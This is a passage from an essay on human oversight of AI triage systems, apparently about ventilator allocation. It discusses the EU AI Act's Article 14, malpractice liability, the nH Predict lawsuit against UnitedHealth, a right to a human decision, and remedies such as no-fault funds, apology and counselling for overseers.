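The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, but it covers many civilian ones. It classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, so a ventilator system would probably qualify. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

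- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

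These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as emergency triage, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind hospitals or their suppliers.

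A hospital could comply with Article 14 on paper and still leave its physician with little control. The article sets no minimum time for a decision, so a physician who can reverse the system's choice but has ninety seconds and forty other patients may satisfy many of its requirements. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people generally cannot do what such policies require. He also thinks the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors escape accountability. He would require an agency to show beforehand that its proposed form of oversight works. A test like that would make Article 14 much stronger.

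### Following or rejecting a machine's advice

In an American malpractice case, the central question is usually whether the physician met the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done. A physician who follows an AI system's unusual recommendation and harms her patient therefore risks liability. She is generally legally safer giving the usual treatment, even if the AI was right. This gives her an incentive to choose the option that is safer for her, and Simpson's commander has the same incentive.

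Ordinary people may see it differently. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults in 2021 to judge a physician whose decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards a physician who accepted the advice than one who rejected it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, they were not similarly lenient towards a physician who rejected it. In a later experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it. A physician could reasonably conclude that the safest course is to follow the AI whenever it recommends standard care. Both studies used hypothetical cases, though, whereas real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate.

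Liability law doesn't fit tragic choices well. There may be no agreed standard of care for choosing between two patients, unless a state or hospital has published triage rules. A physician who follows those rules will be hard to sue, and one who departs from them will have to explain why. If a system decides alone, the family would have to sue the hospital or the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against a software company. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not require proof of carelessness. But the product must have been defective, and a triage system that correctly applied the hospital's rule would not be.

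### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealth, stopped paying for his rehabilitation while his doctors thought he still needed it. In November 2023 his estate and other families sued the company in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care, to override doctors' judgments. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

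The families claim that more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, leaving 99,800 denials that nobody checked. People with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the system's overall error rate could be far lower than 90 per cent. But because so few people appeal, a company could also make many wrong denials and rarely have to defend one.

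The complaint also alleges that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's prediction and disciplined those who did not. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. An employee working to that target would have the formal power to disagree with the prediction but almost no room to depart from it.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims because federal law on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, overrode them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The insurer's documents had told customers that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The families could therefore argue that the company had broken a promise of a human decision, without having to show that everybody has a right to one.

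### A right to a human decision

European data protection law comes close to such a right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, such as when the person has explicitly consented. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve," but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 when it held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

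In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq rejected a general right to have a human make the decision. He considered whether people would be more accurate, whether those affected need to take part and hear reasons, whether machines fail to treat them as individuals, and whether automation harms society more widely. He found that none of these justifies a general right, partly because human decisions often have the same faults. He instead proposed a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*, which courts could enforce and which would let people challenge inaccurate or discriminatory systems.

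The philosopher John Tasioulas is more sympathetic, arguing that people have reason to care about how others reach a decision as well as the result. A robot judge might pass the correct sentence, but it could not take responsibility for that sentence and would not be a fellow citizen bound by the same laws. His argument resembles Susienka's and has the same problem when two patients disagree about who should decide.

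Huq's right would help the 80-year-old if the system had underestimated her chances, because her family could have an expert test the system. It would be little use if the system was accurate and the family objected to the rule. Calibration means that about 30 per cent of patients given a 30 per cent chance survive, which has no bearing on whether survival should decide who gets the ventilator. Tasioulas's argument is stronger on that point, because somebody has to defend the rule, but that person could be the head of the committee that wrote it rather than the physician on duty.

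### What different remedies would do

Most proposals for better oversight aim at accountability, and some of them make the moral burden heavier.

| Remedy | Effect on accountability | Likely effect on moral burden |
|---|---|---|
| A real choice for the overseer | She can give the family her own reasons | Heavier, because she made the choice |
| Enough time and information | Others can fairly question her decision | Less doubt, but closer acquaintance with the patient who loses |
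| A named body that owns the rule | The family knows who must defend it | Part of it moves from the ward to the body |
| No-fault compensation | None, unless an investigation comes with it | Small |
| Explanation and apology | Provides much of what the family is owed | Could go either way |
| Support for the operator | None | Lighter |

A real choice is the hardest to verify. Faas and colleagues warned designers against pseudo-choices, which leave people feeling responsible for an outcome they could not change. An organisation can detect some of these from its own records. Suppose a system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a careful overseer would catch half of the errors. She should then reject about 1 recommendation in 100. The chance that she would approve 500 in a row is:

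$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

A hospital that found such a run would have good reason to suspect she was not really checking, or could not. It should then look at how long she had, what she could see and what happened to colleagues who said no. It could also add made-up cases containing obvious errors to her training sessions, to see whether she notices the errors.

A compensation fund can help a family without a lawsuit. New Zealand's no-fault injury scheme, which began in 1974, covers many injuries caused by medical treatment. But the law excludes any injury caused solely by a decision about allocating resources, which would seem to rule out a claim by the 80-year-old's family. Danaher's proposed insurance fund would need to be broad enough to cover such decisions. In war, the United States sometimes pays the families of civilians it has killed without admitting liability. The UN experts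 called for reparations after the strikes on Iran. A payment made without admitting liability would give the families in Minab money but no account of what happened.

Hospitals have more experience with explanation and apology. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began to tell patients about medical errors and offer compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters. The study had no comparison hospital, and claims may have been falling elsewhere too, but the result suggests that candour need not lead to many more lawsuits. After a tragic choice, though, a hospital may have no error to admit, so it would have to apologise for the loss and for its own part in the shortage.

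Support for operators includes counselling, time off and conversations with colleagues who have been through something similar. It is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at the burden. But an army or hospital could also use it to avoid fixing problems that counselling can't solve, such as an officer having only twenty seconds per target.

### Redesigning the ventilator case

Suppose that the hospital adopts all six remedies.

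1. A panel that includes patients' representatives publishes the allocation rule. The likelier survivor gets the ventilator, and staff draw lots if the two chances are within five percentage points.
2. The AI system estimates both patients' chances and shows its reasons.
3. A triage officer, who is treating neither patient, sees both full records. She has 15 minutes and may overrule the system if she records why.
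4. A member of the panel meets the family of the patient who did not get the ventilator, explains what happened and apologises for the loss.
5. A fund supports that patient's dependants.
6. The triage officer can have confidential counselling and time away from the role.

The officer's freedom to overrule the system conflicts with the panel's responsibility for the rule. The panel answers for the result if she follows the system, but she answers for it herself if she overrules it. A cautious officer will therefore never overrule it, and her choice will gradually become one in name only. The hospital could also make her answer for *following* the system whenever she had information that it lacked. This would give her a real choice again, but it would also return much of the burden that the panel was supposed to lift.

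Fifteen minutes of careful thought also has a price. Suppose that the delay lowers the chance of survival by two percentage points for whoever gets the ventilator. Over 100 pairs of patients, that costs two lives. With the survival chances used earlier, 60 and 30 per cent, each correct override saves 0.3 lives on average and each mistaken one loses 0.3. To make up for the delay, the officer's correct overrides would have to outnumber her mistaken ones by about seven:

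$$\frac{2}{0.3} \approx 6.7$$

If the reviewer overruled the system ten times, she would have to be right in about nine of those cases. The hospital could ventilate the patient by hand while she decides, or call on her only when the records contradict each other. If her overrides are seldom right, having her review fewer cases would save lives, but most families would then hear that no person had considered their relative's case individually.

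It is also hard to decide who should talk to the family. The panel member can defend the rule but never saw the 80-year-old's records. The officer can say what she looked at and why it did not change the result, which is probably what the daughter wants to know. Meeting the daughter might help the officer, as wrestling with the decision helped the emergency physician in Washington State. It might also make her a moral crumple zone, blamed by an angry family for the effects of budget decisions the board made out of their sight. A sensible compromise would be for the panel member always to attend and for the officer to decide whether to join. Some families would then get a less complete answer than others because their officer did not feel able to attend.

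Counselling can conflict with learning from mistakes. Suppose the officer tells a counsellor that she noticed an odd blood test result but did not have time to follow it up. The engineers and the family need to know this, but if the counsellor has to report it, the next officer may say nothing. The hospital could ask the officer for a factual report before any counselling starts and keep the counselling private. That protects both purposes fairly well, as long as an honest report does not end her career.

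If families have to give up their right to sue in return for money from the fund, the hospital may never have to produce its records. An unconditional payment avoids this but costs more. Paying €50,000 to each family would cost €5 million for 100 tragic allocations. The hospital's board would hardly notice if the money came from a national fund, but it would have a strong reason to buy more ventilators before the next emergency if the money came from the hospital's own budget. However, a poor hospital might have to take the €5 million from other patients' care, and in a worldwide shortage there might be no ventilators to buy.
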